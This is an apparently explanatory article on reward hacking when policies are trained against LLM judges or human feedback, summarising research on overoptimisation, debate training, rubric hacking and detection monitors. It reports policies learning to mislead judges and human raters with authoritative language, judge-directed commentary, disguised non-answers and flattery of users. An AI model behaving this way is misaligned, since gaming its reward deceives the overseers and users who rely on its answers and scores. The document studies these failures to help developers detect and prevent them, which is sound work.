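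Routing difficult cases to people works only if those cases can be identified. A judge's uncertainty, or disagreement within a panel, will find close calls, but a bias produces confident verdicts that similar judges share, so neither signal will flag those errors. If a judge is confidently wrong on 5% of pairs, routing by uncertainty may send none of them to a person. A random sample of 100 pairs would contain five of these errors on average, and would contain none less than 1% of the time. A developer who routes difficult cases to people therefore also needs people to label a random sample of the other cases.

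## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a judge

Developers usually test a judge on model answers written before any training against that judge. Reinforcement learning then changes the answers in response to the judge's scores, so whatever the judge overrates becomes more common. A judge that scores nearly every ordinary answer correctly can therefore still be a poor training signal.

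### A judge that errs once in a thousand answers

Suppose most of a policy's answers to medical questions are incomplete, some are thorough and correct, and one in a thousand sounds expert but is wrong. The judge gives these expert-sounding wrong answers full marks.

| Kind of answer | Share at the start | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 70% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thorough and correct | 29.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
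| Impressive but wrong | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.0 |

As in the earlier formula, the best policy under the drift penalty multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the judge's score. A smaller $\beta$ means harder training.

| $\beta$ | Incomplete | Thorough and correct | Impressive but wrong | Average judge's score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
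| 1/10 | 10% | 88% | 2% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 1/20 | 0.5% | 84% | 15% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 1/30 | 0% | 43% | 57% | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 1/40 | 0% | 9% | 91% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

Training helps at first, because thorough answers replace incomplete ones and the judge scores both correctly. Once the incomplete answers are nearly gone, the policy can raise its score only by giving more of the impressive but wrong ones. The judge is the same in every row, but at $\beta = 1/30$ it misjudges more than half of what the policy writes. A developer who watched only the judge's score would see steady improvement.

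### The pattern in reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies on a smaller model's score and checked the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

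The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$
R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),
$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The score is back at its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times as far out. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the peak came later and was higher. The drift penalty acted like stopping early: it halted the policy at some point on the curve but gave no better quality for the same drift.

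Gao and colleagues also worked out what happens if the reward model's errors are pure noise. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, each extra point of score brings

$$
\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}
$$

points of quality. With equal variances that is half a point, which is disappointing but never negative. So noise of this kind can't explain the fall. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where its score no longer tracks quality. If most of the errors by Lee's smallest judge were noise, that would help explain why it still trained a good policy, though the training may also have stopped early enough.

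Dropping the reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO when quality is measured by GPT-4's comparisons. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for the number of preference labels, so developers can't use them to estimate how many more labels they would need to postpone the peak.

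### A weaker judge and a stronger policy

The 2022 experiments used reward models, with another model as the standard of truth. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM judge on problems with known answers. The policy was a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The researchers chose a weak judge because whoever trains the most capable model has only less capable ones to supervise it. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

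The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge read a problem and the policy's solution, but not the known answer, and decided whether the solution's final answer was correct. It judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the fraction of times it judged the answer correct, so six out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run with verifiable rewards.

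On problems held back from training, reward under the plain judge kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one, declined steadily. The judge never changed, so the decline came from changes in the policy's solutions. They increasingly relied on authoritative language and unjustified shortcuts, and included commentary that addressed the judge and did nothing to solve the problem. One such habit appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

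### A critic with the opposite interest

In the second arrangement, called debate, the policy writes a solution and then, as a critic, writes a short argument against it. The judge reads both before voting. If the solver's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1-r$, so the critic gets more reward when it shows the judge a flaw that the judge would have missed. The critic is as capable as the solver because they are the same model.

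| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Plain judge | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| Known answers (verifiable reward) | 77.30% |

The critic recovered

$$
\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%
$$

of the gap between the plain judge and verifiable rewards. Two points is a modest gain, from three runs with the plain judge, four with a critic and one with known answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but admit this is overconfident, because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

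Results after the peak matter more than the peak itself, because finding each run's peak relied on the known answers, and a developer without answers could easily train well past it. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its best for many further steps, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as informative as before. Comparing only peaks therefore makes the plain judge look better than it would in practice.

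The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials its criticisms grew longer, and it won on almost all problems because the judge favoured length. A solver that loses whatever it writes gets no useful training signal. The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded them. All three limits kept the game balanced, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The limits also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that without such a restriction, debate training will by default produce critics that exploit the judge.

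Instructions had less influence than rewards. One version of the prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did and behaved like a critic told to attack. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. The same effect helped the developer when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, because training overrode that instruction and peak accuracy was about the same as usual.

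The researchers weakened the judge to see how much its ability mattered, turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy exploited this weaker judge sooner. Adding one critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, bringing accuracy close to that of the ordinary judge with a critic. The solver's reply had not helped with the ordinary judge. The debates were poor, with the critic mostly bluffing and the solver answering with emphasis and accusations. The researchers don't fully understand why accuracy improved anyway.

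Several simpler methods failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of voting on one, the policy exploited it faster. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered peak performance and made the later decline steeper. A critic that didn't train along with the solver gave results similar to or worse than the plain judge's. Debate also has drawbacks, because half of each batch trains the critic, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its original value to keep training stable.

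These results come from mathematics, where a real error can settle the argument. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to separate sound reasoning from persuasion on subjective questions. They also describe a concurrent project by Wells and colleagues in which debate made solutions more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge. The results may differ because that project used easier problems, most of which the policy could solve from the start. Debate is a promising remedy, but so far the evidence that it stops reward hacking comes from one laboratory and one kind of task.

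### Why held-back problems don't reveal the trouble

A model that performs much better on its training problems than on new ones has overfit the training set. In Kenton's experiments, this gap in reward was much larger with verifiable rewards than with either form of judge, and training on a fifth of the problems increased that difference.

A small gap in reward shows that whatever the policy learned carries over to new problems, even if it learned to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this happens because mathematical skill depends a good deal on the particular problem, whereas a weakness in the judge may be the same for every problem. A policy that has learned to exploit such a weakness on a few hundred problems can then do so on all the others. Even a handful of exploitable problems in the training set could affect the policy's behaviour everywhere.

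### Human feedback has the same weakness

Replacing the judge with people doesn't solve this, because people also overrate some answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then paid people to decide whether answers from before and after training were correct, allowing three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program.

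| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the share of correct answers. The trained policies argued more consistently for wrong answers, with evidence that sounded better, and wrote faulty programs that passed the few tests people thought to run. The programmers who evaluated this work spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and still made more mistakes, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. Policies trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

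Researchers have often cited this study as proof that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the study's code and found that the story task was nearly impossible to learn honestly. The reward model never saw the story, and the policy saw only the opening, which GPT-4o estimated was not enough to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. Training could therefore make the answers more plausible but could hardly make them more accurate.

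Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but again hid the story from the reward model and cut it short for the policy, accuracy stayed near chance without falling. They tested only one of the three versions and used no human evaluators. Wen's team replied that they had restricted the view by design, because hurried raters can't read whole documents either.

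That reply has some force, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention the missing text. In the programming task, the reward came from two easy tests, not from people, though the researchers chose the tests to imitate how people check programs. The study is good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a policy trained on a reward that doesn't separate correct answers from plausible ones, but it can't show how often normal RLHF produces such a policy.

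On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, according to a user who quoted the explanation on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI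 had no test for flattery and released it anyway.

The trial with users was a weak check because it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up ratings used in the reward. Users who enjoyed being flattered would have raised both the reward and the measured success. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' reactions has misled people in practice, but distinguish it from using paid annotators, who aren't usually judging answers about themselves. Annotators probably give a safer signal on flattery, but not on errors they lack the time or knowledge to find.

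### Stronger judges

Using a better judge helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies at Scale AI on medical and scientific questions, varying only the model that applied the rubric. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the criteria that this judge had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

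| Judge used in training | Agreement with the panel on untrained answers (medical, science) | New credits the panel rejected, medical | New credits the panel rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini had an agreement rate of 83%, but by the end of the medical run about two-thirds of the new credit it gave was undeserved. On HealthBench, the policy trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

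But a judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. When the panel had the rubric, it preferred the policy from the stronger judge's medical run to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored about 1.1 points higher for completeness but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. Mahmoud and colleagues haven't shown that this imbalance caused the decline, but a decline would be a natural result of rewarding content and rarely penalising mistakes.

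Letting the judge reason before it scores changes the outcome of training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores. When the judges scored without reasoning, every policy ended up with a high reward from its own judge and a falling score from the gold standard. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a drift penalty didn't prevent it.

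Policies trained with reasoning judges also scored well with the gold judge, but one of them, a small Llama model, did so by deceiving it. The policy had learned to avoid the task and surround its non-answer with text that made avoiding it look correct. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in all 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target the pattern, but this didn't help. The same strategy also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge in a public creative writing benchmark, where the Llama policy scored 89.6% and ranked above several far more capable models.

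Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict the difference between judges. The largest judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly more than the smallest of these reasoning judges (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect), yet the two led to opposite results. The deception may have carried over because the reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and so shared its weaknesses. Reasoning judges trained without that reasoning produced the usual rise and fall. The result also casts some doubt on experiments that, like Mahmoud's, measure quality with stronger models. It is safer to measure quality against known answers, as Kenton does.

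### Changing the judge during training

If a reward model goes wrong on unfamiliar answers, a developer can retrain it on the policy's latest ones. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose the policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold score is

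$$
k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k .
$$

Four rounds therefore add about $1.4\,bd$ compared with one, and each further round adds less. This is a calculation under simple assumptions, which they did not test. It also assumes that fresh labels come from the gold standard. If they come from an LLM judge that overrates impressive wrong answers, the new reward model will learn to overrate them too.

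Developers can revise a rubric's criteria during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such updates respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown. It proposes simulating exploitation and repairing the rubric before training starts, though a simulation may miss exploits that emerge during a long training run.

A simpler method is to make the reward less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random selection of the criteria at each step, and ignoring 30–50% of them worked best. Scores from a stronger judge improved by up to 3% on a difficult part of HealthBench and up to 7% on a set of research questions. The gains were small, but the method costs almost nothing. It probably works because an answer that exploits the judge on one criterion is no longer rewarded for it every time.

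### Knowing when to stop

Stopping training when quality peaks would avoid most of the damage, but the judge's score doesn't show when that happens. In all four of Mahmoud's main runs, the training judge's score was highest at or near the end, including the two in which quality had peaked much earlier.

When a policy starts exploiting its judge also varies widely. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known preference in a judge by adding a bonus whenever an answer had a certain feature. In six of eight runs the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in successful answers, presumably because ordinary training was already making the feature more common. A preference for something good answers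 often have, such as detail, is therefore particularly easy for a policy to exploit.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language model could find the starting point from the training records, without access to the planted bonus. Two monitors that inspected each step separately missed three of the six cases. An agent that compared early answers with late ones and ran its own calculations found all six, and its best version was off by 20 steps on average. However, each run had only one planted preference, while a real judge has many.

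Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in front of it, and a program then calculates how probable the same answers would be without the rubric. For a prompt $x$, rubric $C$ and answer $y$, the measure is the average per token of

$$
\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x, C).
$$

The measure starts below zero and rises as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being prompted. With the weak judge, it stopped rising partway through training, and in every run it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But because the measure depends on the rubric, it is unlikely to reveal a decline in something the rubric doesn't mention.

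Where no program can check the answers, a developer still needs experts to mark samples of the policy's latest work. If accuracy is around 73% and the experts mark a fresh sample of 1,000 answers at each of two points in the run, the measured change has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a smaller decline could go unnoticed. At the earlier estimate of $28,000 per check, ten checks would cost $280,000. The judge's verdicts can reduce that cost only to the extent that they correlate with the truth, and in Kenton's runs with the plain judge, that correlation fell as training continued.
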